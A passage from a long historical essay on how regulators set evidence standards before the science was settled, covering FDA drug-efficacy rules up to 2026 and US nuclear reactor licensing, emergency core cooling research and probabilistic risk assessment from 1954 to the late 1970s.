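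Recent causal studies examine other reforms. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studies a 2015 Chinese reform that aimed to clear a backlog of drug applications and shorten waiting times, so it is more relevant to the effects of delay than to those of requiring proof. *Regulating the Innovators* (Parker Rogers, 2022) compares types of medical device that the FDA had moved to lighter regulation with types it had not. Innovation rose in the deregulated types, especially among small and inexperienced firms, without a measurable rise in serious injuries. This makes Peltzman's general claim more believable, though a device that regulators consider safe enough for lighter rules is an easier case for deregulation than an untested drug.

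So Peltzman was very likely right that the law and its administration reduced the supply of new drugs, though by less than the gap he measured. His finding that the law did little to keep out useless drugs depends on trusting doctors' impressions, and the tax figure depends on that finding.

### Psychiatric drugs and the review of old medicines

In *Before Prozac* (2009), the historian Edward Shorter makes the related charge that the review of drugs already on sale took useful psychiatric medicines away from patients because studies from the 1950s could not meet a standard the FDA wrote later. Healy repeats the charge, saying that many effective drugs disappeared when their makers chose not to run new trials.

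Many older trials were small, so a good drug could easily have had a poor record. Suppose 30 percent of depressed patients recover on placebo and 50 percent on a drug, which would make the drug valuable. A trial with 30 patients in each group would have only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference, while a trial with 100 in each group would have a better than four in five chance. The maker of such a drug might then have decided against a bigger trial simply because the patent had run out and competitors would share the benefit.

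Even a good trial could fail to show that an effective drug worked. Healy notes that imipramine, the leading antidepressant of its day, did no better than placebo when Lasagna tested it. In 1965 Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council reported on a trial in about 250 hospital patients with depression. Imipramine beat placebo in that trial, but phenelzine, which doctors still prescribe for depression, did not.

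That makes it likely that the review removed some drugs that worked, but it doesn't show which ones or how many, and Healy names no psychiatric drug that patients lost this way. The imipramine trials are also a reason not to rely on the doctors who wanted the old drugs back. If a real benefit is so hard to detect in a controlled comparison, a psychiatrist could hardly have seen it reliably in the clinic. Better evidence would be a later trial showing that a withdrawn drug worked, or worse outcomes in the United States than in a country that kept it. The FDA could have reduced the risk of losing useful drugs by paying for trials of promising ones whose patents had expired. Congress had put the burden of proof on makers, which works badly when no maker stands to gain from showing that a drug works.

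### Trials without an efficacy law

Randomised trials were spreading independently of the drug law. Britain had no statute requiring proof of efficacy until its Medicines Act of 1968 came into force in 1971, but the Medical Research Council had been running randomised trials since the 1940s. In the United States, Freis led a study of 143 men with high blood pressure at Veterans Administration hospitals. Its 1967 results showed severe complications in 27 of the men on placebo and two of those on drugs. The National Institutes of Health funded a trial of diabetes treatments that began enrolling patients in 1961 and found more deaths among those taking the pill tolbutamide. Healy writes that the FDA had had no reason to doubt the pill's effectiveness.

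American doctors were also asking for better evidence. Lasagna had called for a law on efficacy in 1956, and in 1959 he and other specialists began advising The Medical Letter, a new publication that reviewed drugs independently. But voluntary evaluation could be abandoned. The American Medical Association ran its own unit for evaluating drugs and kept a list of ones to avoid. According to Healy, the association closed the unit because this work was costing its journal advertising revenue that it needed for a political fight.

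The public trials also mostly tested drugs that doctors were already using. Healy says that by 1962 only one drug, thalidomide, had been through a placebo-controlled trial before it came to market. Lasagna had tested it as a sleeping pill and found it effective and safe. Healy must mean the American market, because thalidomide was already on sale in Europe. "Only one" is hard to believe as an exact count, but it fits Lasagna's testimony to the Senate.

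Medical devices provide a comparison within the same country. President Kennedy proposed legislation on devices in 1962 too, but the thalidomide scandal pushed it aside (Fraser, Redberg and Melvin, *The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices*, 2025). For the next 14 years companies could sell most devices without showing that they worked. The same universities and hospitals were available to test them, and the controlled trial was just as well known. In 1970 a government study group said it was "distressed by the lack of data" and by how readily people accepted makers' claims. Its chairman cited 512 deaths linked to heart valves and 89 linked to pacemakers.

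The comparison between drugs and devices is imperfect, because surgeons cannot easily give a placebo pacemaker, engineers change their designs more often than chemists change a molecule, and the evidence for older drugs in 1970 was often very poor too. Still, eight years after the drug law, companies had to run controlled trials for a new drug but not for a new heart valve. Knowing about controlled trials had not been enough to make device companies run them.

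A count of all trials by year and country would be better evidence if it showed a change of pace after 1962. Published trials are a poor substitute, because companies left unwelcome results in their files, as Upjohn did with Panalba. European countries also began tightening their own drug rules in 1965, so the United States was unusual for only a few years.

Without the law, public funders and university doctors would probably still have made the randomised trial the norm in academic medicine. The law most likely contributed by making companies pay for such a trial of almost every new drug before selling it. It also gave companies a reason to want common rules. Nightingale reports that the FDA's guidelines for particular classes of drug began with complaints from companies and investigators that nobody had told them which studies they needed.

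### One trial or two

Because the 1962 law used the plural "investigations", the FDA usually asked for at least two convincing trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one, plus "confirmatory evidence" from other sources. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced in February 2026 that this would become the normal requirement. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

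They concede that there was a sound statistical reason for two trials. A useless drug has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But they argue that companies no longer test substances blindly, because researchers often know how a drug acts and can measure whether it reaches its target. They add that a second trial does not fix a badly designed first one. They estimate that one such trial costs between $30 million and $150 million. They would still ask for more than one if a drug's mechanism were unclear, or if the trial had measured only a short-term or surrogate outcome.

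A second trial matters more when fewer of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and that a trial passes 90 percent of working drugs and 2.5 percent of useless ones. With one trial, 90 good drugs pass and so do about 22 useless ones, so roughly a fifth of the approved drugs do nothing. A second trial cuts the useless ones to about one in every two batches of 1,000, but also loses nine of the good drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 work, one trial lets through 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones, fewer than 3 percent of the total. This is Peltzman's trade-off again, except that the regulator can adjust the standard to what is already known about each drug.

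The FDA's revised draft guide of June 2026 takes a similar approach. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient if a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, while a weaker result may be enough if other evidence is strong. Confirmatory evidence can come from trials of related drugs, studies of how the drug acts, or records of how the disease runs without treatment. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) does not change the legal definition of substantial evidence, and still treats a randomised comparison as generally strong evidence.

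Approval practice had changed before the policy did. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. The share of studies sponsored by industry rose as support from the National Institutes of Health fell. Kaplan worries that the evidence for safety and effectiveness has become weaker.

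The announcement was contentious inside the agency. Richard Pazdur, who left as head of its drug centre in 2025, said he was sent a press release with a quotation already written for him and asked to agree to it, according to BioSpace's *‘Just Agree to It’*. Makary resigned in May 2026. In July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, said that certain policies Makary had published in journals were not official, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The article on single trials was not one of the two at issue. Comments on the draft guide closed in September. Until the FDA issues a final version, its formal guidance on the question dates from 1998.

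## Licensing nuclear reactors before anyone could test their accidents, 1954–1988

Specialists already knew how to run controlled trials when Congress asked for proof that drugs work, but nobody had an equivalent method for reactors when the Atomic Energy Act let private companies build them in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had created in 1946 mainly to make nuclear weapons, had to both license private plants and promote the industry. It could license a plant only if the public would have "adequate protection", and it had to decide for itself what was adequate.

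A reactor splits uranium atoms into intensely radioactive fragments called fission products. These keep giving off heat after the operators shut the reactor down, so fuel that loses its cooling water can melt and let them escape. No company was going to melt the core of a full-size power station to find out what would escape. There was also almost no record of accidents to learn from, because few reactors had run and most of those were government reactors at remote sites.

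AEC officials therefore put off writing detailed standards. Harold Price, who ran the licensing work, told Congress in 1956 that it would be fruitless to try before engineers had developed and proved particular types of reactor, according to *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker 1997). The AEC still let companies build reactors in the meantime, and officials judged each design separately.

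### Distance

The oldest safeguard was isolation. By 1948 a committee of scientists advising the AEC, led by the physicist Edward Teller, had a rule of thumb for how far people should live from a reactor:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, about three times the electricity it sends out. A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat needed an empty circle around it with a radius of one mile. A large power station producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need a radius of about 17 miles, an area of more than 900 square miles.

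The committee assumed that the reactor had no protective building and that half of its fission products escaped in a cloud. A person at the edge of the circle would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. Basing the radius on the square root of the reactor's power makes sense if the dose is proportional to that power and falls with the square of the distance. A reactor four times as powerful would then need twice the radius.

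Some of the government's own reactors could not meet the formula. At Hanford in Washington State, where the AEC made plutonium for weapons, a 250-megawatt reactor needed a five-mile radius, and the circles around the reactors extended past the edge of the site. Bartel (2016) writes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an official booklet on the history of risk assessment, that the committee asked General Electric, which operated Hanford, for foolproof safety devices. The company never found any, but the reactors kept running because the weapons programme needed the plutonium.

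Sending electricity over long distances is expensive, so private companies wanted plants near the cities they served and objected to the empty land the formula required around each reactor. Engineers offered them containment, a strong, nearly airtight building around the reactor that would make the empty land unnecessary, provided the building held. General Electric put a steel one around a submarine test reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany and its neighbours, and nearly all later American power reactors had something similar.

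### The worst case on paper

Congress wanted to know how bad an accident could be, because companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from lawsuits. Senator Clinton Anderson asked the AEC for an estimate in July 1956. Officials planning the study warned that on many points they could do "little more than make intelligent guesses". Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory carried out the study, which the AEC published in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740.

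The imaginary reactor in the study produced 500 megawatts of heat and stood about 30 miles from a major city. It had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly a full stock of fission products. The researchers considered three accidents, in several kinds of weather:

- The fission products left the reactor core but stayed inside the containment building. Nobody was likely to be hurt.
- The most volatile fission products and 1 percent of the strontium escaped into the air. Between 2 and 900 people died.
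- Half of all the fission products escaped. The estimates ran from no deaths to 3,400, from no injuries to 43,000, and from $500,000 of property damage to about $7 billion.

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that the worst case required a reactor to lose its cooling water and then both the emergency cooling and the containment to fail. The researchers had no sound way to estimate how likely this was, so they asked experts. Some refused to give a number, and others put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The researchers admitted that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". With 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths in each accident, the most pessimistic figure gives an average of three deaths a year, or roughly one chance in 50 million for each American. The most optimistic figure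 gives a risk 10,000 times smaller.

People remembered WASH-740's estimate of 3,400 deaths better than the odds of such an accident. Time magazine later judged that the report had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the AEC did not publish a 1965 update that put the worst case at 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage.

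Later in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to cover up to $500 million of damage beyond what private insurers would. General Electric had told Congress that without such a law it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois. This complicates Ball's argument that ordinary liability law can restrain makers while the science matures. Liability might have delayed private reactors until insurers understood the risk, roughly as someone who wants science first should hope, but Congress removed that restraint to get the industry started.

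Anderson also used the Act to make licensing more public. It required the AEC to publish the safety reports of its advisory committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and to hold a public hearing on each reactor. Critics later used the hearings to ask for the missing evidence.

### The maximum credible accident and the siting rule of 1962

The AEC planned for the *maximum credible accident*, the most harmful release that a single equipment failure or operating error could realistically cause. Planning for the worst accident anyone could imagine would have restricted reactors to sites hundreds of miles from towns. For reactors cooled by ordinary water, officials chose a complete break in a large coolant pipe. They assumed that the fuel would melt and release nearly 16 percent of the fission products into the containment building, which would stay intact and leak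 only 0.1 percent of its contents a day.

In 1959 the AEC proposed general distances between reactors and towns. Companies complained that the numbers were too rigid and the wording too vague. Philip Sporn, an electricity executive, warned that any standard, however "broad and super safe", would be hard to change later. The AEC withdrew the proposal, but leaving everything to judgement also drew complaints. Officials in Jamestown, New York, protested that the AEC had rejected their site for failing requirements that did not exist when they first discussed it, and members of Congress pressed for written criteria.

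Clifford Beck, who was in charge of evaluating reactor hazards at the AEC, tried again in 1960. This time the safeguards committee objected. Its members said nobody could support his numbers with experiments, and that publishing them would give the public false confidence and discourage work on better ones. Beck told the commissioners that setting figures would instead make companies work harder to "beat the system" by showing that their own reactors deserved more favourable ones.

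The AEC adopted the criteria in 1962, describing them as guidance. An applicant needed to control an exclusion area large enough that a person at its edge would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the first two hours of the accident. A zone with few residents surrounded this area, and the same limits applied at the zone's outer edge for the whole accident. The nearest town of more than 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than that outer edge. Beck's staff took the 25 rem limit from a once-in-a-lifetime emergency limit for radiation workers, but they had no accepted source for the 300 rem limit.

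The AEC's old formula would have required an empty radius of about eight miles around the Dresden reactor, which produced 630 megawatts of heat. The new method gave half a mile, exactly what Dresden had. Although the permitted dose was now much lower, the distance shrank, mainly because the calculation assumed that the containment would work. The AEC had written the criteria to fit its earlier decisions, so the match with Dresden does not independently support the method.

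### Building first and settling safety later

Companies needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, which let the AEC postpone hard questions. The Fermi reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, was the test case. It was a breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, and its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The safeguards committee had grave reservations about building breeders before there was more experimental evidence. The AEC granted the construction permit in 1956 anyway, and three labour unions sued.

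In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC, so construction could go ahead while safety questions remained open. The company would have to answer them before it received an operating licence. This had some merit, because research could continue during construction and the company bore the cost if the answers were bad. But the AEC would make its final decision after the company had spent the money, when it would be hardest to refuse.

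The Fermi plant received its operating licence in December 1965. On 5 October 1966, two of its fuel assemblies partly melted (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). Engineers eventually found that two pieces of zirconium had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. The designers had added the pieces to spread out molten fuel in an accident, but the company had left them off its construction drawings. No sodium leaked. The AEC learned little from the accident about large water-cooled plants, but the accident showed that an extra safety device could itself start one.

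### Emergency cooling becomes the main safeguard

By 1966 companies were applying to build much larger reactors, and the AEC's experts had realised that a large core might breach the containment if it melted. A task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said so publicly in October 1967. The siting criteria had assumed that the fuel would melt and the containment would hold. The AEC now had to make sure that the emergency core cooling system would keep the fuel from melting.

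The fuel sits in thin zirconium tubes called cladding. If the largest pipe breaks, the hot, pressurised water around the tubes rushes out, mostly as steam. The chain reaction stops, but the fission products in a 3,000-megawatt reactor still give off about 200 megawatts of heat just after shutdown. The emergency system has to get new water to the fuel before the cladding fails. Hot cladding can swell and block the channels between the tubes. As it gets hotter it reacts with steam, which produces more heat, gives off hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle. If the brittle tubes shatter, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through.

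Ergen's task force, half of whose members came from industry, said the AEC could place "sufficient reliance" on existing systems. But Ergen and a minority of his colleagues complained that many of the draft's conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". The safeguards committee was also dissatisfied and wanted more research on emergency cooling and on designs that could survive a melted core.

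The AEC was already building LOFT, short for "loss-of-fluid test", at its testing station in Idaho. LOFT was a 50-megawatt reactor in which researchers would break a pipe on purpose. Preliminary "semiscale" tests on small, electrically heated models began in 1965. LOFT was originally meant to study an accident that nobody interrupted, but in 1967 the AEC made emergency cooling the main subject. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, planned the first tests with nuclear fuel for 1971.

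By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main nuclear tests before late 1974. The change of purpose had nearly halted construction for two years, and AEC officials thought Phillips was managing the project badly. The AEC also insisted on strict quality standards for the test reactor. According to Idaho National Laboratory's history, the contractors could not get the main pump and heat exchanger on schedule. Meanwhile the AEC was moving money to breeder reactors. Its spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971.

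The licensing system made safety research harder to fund. The government's budget office asked why the AEC needed to spend more on this research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. Manufacturers paid for work on their own designs and shared the cost of some other projects, but they resisted paying for more. An AEC adviser who met them gathered that they thought whoever raised safety questions should pay to answer them.

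Wagner's account of company incentives assumes that the regulator bears the burden of proof. In reactor licensing, the companies bore it, yet they behaved much as she would predict, because the AEC accepted engineering judgement as proof. An experiment could cost a manufacturer money and raise new doubts about a plant the AEC was ready to approve without one.

### The Idaho tests

In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four semiscale tests of emergency cooling. They heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break. The contractor reported "little or no cooling".

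A real core was 12 feet long, and a real plant had two to four cooling loops where the model had one. Emergency water there would have other paths to the core, so the tests did not show that a real plant's emergency system would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, and that cast doubt on the calculations the AEC was relying on to license plants.

Experiments at Oak Ridge raised a second problem. Manufacturers maintained that cladding would survive below 2,700°F. The Oak Ridge researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F, and that it could swell much more than industry tests had suggested.

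The AEC tried to keep the semiscale results quiet, but the Washington Post reported them on 26 May 1971. By then the researchers had dismantled the model to build a better one, and eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT at the Idaho site were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, asked the budget office to restore research funds it had cut. The office offered $2 million. One of Seaborg's senior officials told Congress that the agency needed an extra $30 million or $40 million.

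### From interim criteria to the rule of 1974

Earlier in 1971 the AEC had adopted a general requirement for "abundant emergency core cooling", but it set no numerical limits. In June it issued interim criteria that did. Companies had to calculate what would happen in a pipe break and show that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. They also had to assume, in line with the semiscale tests, that emergency water injected during the first rush of steam would be lost.

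Under the criteria, some plants would have to run at lower power, with estimated reductions ranging from 2 percent at Indian Point 2 in New York to 7 or 8 percent at Turkey Point in Florida. Limiting power gave the AEC an option between approving a plant in full and closing it. The estimates also showed how much output plants would lose because no one knew how much margin their cooling systems had.

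Walker concludes that the AEC hurried out the criteria mainly for political reasons, before its own task force had finished. It wanted to reassure the public and the boards that decided individual licences, but it reassured neither. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called for a halt to new operating licences. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, reported that his staff doubted whether the temperature limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. By December the AEC had drafted amendments, which its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed in *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972). In the same month the board considering Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to grant a licence.

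The AEC held a national hearing on emergency cooling from January 1972 to July 1973, with about six months of sessions. Semiscale researchers travelled from Idaho to Washington for it. The AEC's regulatory staff submitted its final position, the *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff*, in April 1973. The hearing made the dispute among specialists public, which the AEC had tried to avoid two years earlier.

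The commissioners announced the final rule in December 1973, and it took effect in 1974. It lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F and allowed oxidation to consume no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. Companies still had to show by calculation that they would meet the limits, but the rule now prescribed many of the assumptions. For example, they had to add 20 percent to the standard estimate of the heat from fission products.

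The AEC's instructions for calculating temperatures in a reactor accident came close to being a test method, because two engineers who followed them should get similar answers. But under the OECD's guide to judging tests, a method should be relevant as well as reliable, and in 1974 nobody knew how closely the calculated temperatures would match those in a real accident. The AEC therefore chose assumptions that would probably make the results too high.

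Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued in 1973 over twenty plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim criteria (Environmental Law Reporter, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). In May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to close the plants or reduce their power, finding that the refusal was not arbitrary (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. NRC*, 1975). The judges in the Panalba case could rely on an existing consensus about controlled trials, but the AEC won even though specialists had no such consensus about emergency cooling. That weakens the claim that courts must reject rules written before the science as arbitrary, although a ruling that an agency acted reasonably does not establish that its numbers are right.

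### Larger experiments and the revision of 1988

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work. For licensing, it used computer programs that followed the cautious assumptions in the rule. It also used programs meant to predict what would really happen, which researchers needed experiments to check.

LOFT's researchers ran 44 experiments over nine years, ending in July 1985. Six simulated large pipe breaks with nuclear fuel in the core. The first of these six took place in December 1978, about seven years later than Phillips had planned and nearly five years after the rule it might have informed.

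Germany, Japan and the United States also ran a joint programme on large pipe breaks, described by the German reactor safety organisation GRS (2021). Germany built and operated the Upper Plenum Test Facility, and Japan the Cylindrical Core Test Facility. The United States supplied advanced instruments and checked its TRAC computer program against the results. The German facility reproduced parts of a reactor vessel at full scale, which answered the most obvious objection to the tests in Idaho, that their nine-inch core was too small.

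By the late 1980s the research had shown that the prescribed calculations were very conservative and that some of their assumptions were physically unrealistic. The NRC reviewed this research on emergency core cooling systems (ECCS) and loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs) in *Compendium of ECCS Research for Realistic LOCA Analysis*, which ran to 1,348 pages in draft.

In 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let companies use realistic calculations. Companies had to estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the unchanged limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent. A company could replace an assumption with evidence and perhaps run its plant at higher power. Engineers had estimated that realistic methods could save $50 million to $100 million on each future plant.

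### How much of the research came from the rule

The AEC started the semiscale tests in 1965 and planned LOFT before it had any detailed requirement for emergency cooling, so the 1974 rule cannot have created the main American experiments. The semiscale results led to the interim criteria and the hearing, and these led to the rule.

The rule probably did more to sustain the research and give it a purpose. Before 1971 the AEC let LOFT fall years behind and cut the budget for related work, because it was licensing plants regardless of the test results. The public controversy made the results matter, and Seaborg asked for more money before there were any new criteria. After 1974 the cautious assumptions gave companies a financial reason to want better data. This is close to what Beck predicted in 1960, except that governments built the big test facilities, so companies hoping to get around the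 cautious assumptions could wait for public research to help them.

Some of this work would have happened without the American rule. Germany and Japan had their own reactors to regulate and reasons to study pipe breaks, and American researchers would probably have completed LOFT in some form. But the United States seems less likely to have kept paying for such a large programme if the AEC had gone on accepting the manufacturers' calculations, because the budget shrank in the years when it did.

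The strongest case for waiting is for delaying the reactors themselves. The AEC could have allowed a few small plants at remote sites and held back the large ones until LOFT had run. Its staff applied a mild version of this policy by refusing to approve reactors inside cities until there was better evidence about their safety systems. Holding back all large plants would have delayed them by a decade or more, unless the industry and Congress had grown impatient and finished LOFT sooner. There was little reason to delay only the rules, because companies kept building plants that the AEC would later have to restrict or alter.

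In 1967 Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on safety research, rightly complained that the AEC was putting too much effort into accidents with only a remote chance of happening. Researchers spent much of the next two decades studying the sudden break of a reactor's largest pipe, but the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a much smaller leak.

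## Putting numbers on reactor accident risk, 1967–1995

The emergency cooling rule did not require engineers to estimate how often a reactor's largest pipe would break or anything else would go wrong. A plant could pass with a wide margin and still face more danger from a sticking valve or an operator's mistake than from a broken pipe. AEC officials used their judgement to decide which accidents were "credible". In Bartel's examples, designers had to plan for a loss of outside power but could ignore a meteor strike. Many possible accidents fell between these two.

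General Electric wanted the AEC to use probabilities instead. According to the American Nuclear Society, the company argued in the late 1960s that the official list of accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The company also had a commercial interest, because it hoped the AEC would ease containment requirements in return for more reliable emergency cooling, but the AEC refused.

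Officials had reason to distrust the numbers. In 1953 General Electric's statistics director at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the chance of each and combining the estimates. Within eight months the company realised it could not get realistic figures. Its staff could not think of every way a reactor could fail, and none of its statisticians or engineers understood both statistics and the reactors.

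The AEC tried again to estimate the probability of a major accident in the mid-1960s, for its unpublished update of WASH-740. One estimate, based on very little operating experience, was at most one major accident in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Another was one in 100 million to 10 quadrillion reactor-years. AEC staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

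### Farmer's curve

In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed judging accidents by their frequency and consequences together. He plotted an accident's probability against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release, and drew a line across the graph to mark the limit. A design could have small releases fairly often and large ones very rarely, as long as no accident fell above the line.

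The simplest such line would require a release ten times as large to be ten times as rare. Farmer made his steeper because he believed that people minded one large accident more than many small ones. An unsigned comment on the NRC's blog gives the original slope as minus 3/2, so that a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. The commenter says he was a junior engineer on a British reactor design in 1968 and found the curve impossible to use as it stood, because he first had to work out the risk of the whole plant. His story is hard to check, but engineers did still need a way to work out how their own plant compared with Farmer's limit.

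### How a fault tree works

The tool they needed was the *fault tree*, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. An engineer starts with the failure she wants to prevent and works backwards through its possible causes. At each branch she notes whether all the causes must occur together or any one is enough. She then puts in failure rates for the individual parts and calculates the chance of the failure she started with.

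Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and either can supply enough water on its own. Each fails once in every 100 times the plant calls on it. The plant loses its backup water only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both. Peraps the same mechanic fitted the wrong seal to each of them, or they share a power cable. That happens once in 1,000 demands. The other failures, nine in 1,000 for each pump, still coincide only by chance:

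0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about once in 900 demands

The pair is now about eleven times as likely to fail, although neither pump on its own has become less reliable. Shared causes account for more than nine in ten of these double failures. A third identical pump would hardly help. Three independent pumps would fail together once in a million demands, but if the shared causes can also disable the third pump, the plant still loses its water about once in 1,000 demands. A different kind of pump or a separate cable would help more.

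A fault tree gives the chance that one system fails when the plant needs it. To estimate the chance of an accident, analysts use an *event tree*, which starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. In an invented example, small leaks occur once in 500 reactor-years and large pipe breaks once in 10,000, and both require the same two pumps. A small leak followed by pump failure then occurs about once in 460,000 reactor-years, and a large break followed by pump failure about once in 9 million. If operators also misread a gauge and switch off working pumps after one small leak in 100, the figure for small leaks rises to about once in 45,000, and operator error accounts for about nine-tenths of it. The example shows how an ordinary leak and a human error can matter more than the large pipe break at the centre of the rules.

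Reactor makers could calculate accident odds that were far too low by ignoring causes that disable several safeguards at once. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safeguards committee, warned that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine upset such as the loss of its feedwater. He thought that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 demands, because a fire or a manufacturing defect could defeat all the duplicate parts together. A defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion, an estimate that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called "nonsense". Multiplying the odds of a few supposedly independent failures soon gives numbers of that size, since five safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in a quadrillion.

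During this dispute, AEC staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years, and no more than one in 10 million for any single type of accident. Nobody could check whether a plant met this goal, because even with 1,000 reactors running, an accident expected once in 10 million reactor-years would happen on average once in 10,000 years.

### "Till we really know how"

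The AEC began its first full study of accident probabilities mainly because it had to defend reactors it had already licensed. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740, the AEC refused but promised a new study. A 1970 law also required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their projects. The AEC left the worst reactor accidents out of these descriptions because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million, and the EPA pressed it to support that judgement. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) also traces the study to a letter in which Senator Pastore asked for a quantified assessment of reactor safety during the controversy over emergency cooling.

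At first the AEC planned to spend about $200,000 on the study and use a few of its own staff, but they were too busy with licence applications to make any progress. In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to discuss a much bigger study. Hanauer found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but was uneasy about it. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered. Rasmussen warned him that the results would be imprecise, and Hanauer accepted that the team might have to "learn by trying".

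Some of the AEC's leaders hoped the study would end WASH-740's influence, but Commissioner James Ramey feared it would do the opposite. He did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths before producing convincing probabilities, and said he was against the study if it showed a single death. He gave way in May 1973, when Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, so the figure that persuaded the commission was mostly judgement.

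The Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $3 million, according to the historian Thomas Wellock in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. Nearly 60 experts analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and combined fault trees with event trees on a scale nobody had attempted before.

The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, which the final report of October 1975 rounded to about one in 20,000. Many in the industry had thought the chance was one in a million, so the estimate was some 50 times higher than they expected. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have a core melt every 200 years on average, and about an 18 percent chance of at least one in 40 years. The study also found that most core melts would do much less harm outside the plant than people feared.

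The ranking of causes was more useful than the estimate of total risk. Small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe. This is partly because the pressure in the reactor drops quickly when a large pipe breaks, so automatic systems can flood the core using low-pressure pumps. After a small leak the pressure stays high, so the plant needs different pumps and relies more on its operators.

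### The Lewis review

At Ramey's urging, the AEC had added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones. It grew into an executive summary with graphs that showed reactor accidents alongside air crashes, earthquakes and hurricanes. The summary did little to make clear that the core melt frequencies were estimated from the fault trees of two plants, while those for air crashes came from long experience.

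After congressional hearings in 1977, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues published the panel's findings in September 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. They thought it had made the study of reactor safety more rational and provided a way to estimate risks where there was enough data.

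The panel was much more critical of the numbers. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. It blamed thin data, poor statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying shared causes of failure. The study had also dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, made optimistic assumptions about evacuation, and considered only reactors running at full power. The panel called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained of the summary's "soothing tones".

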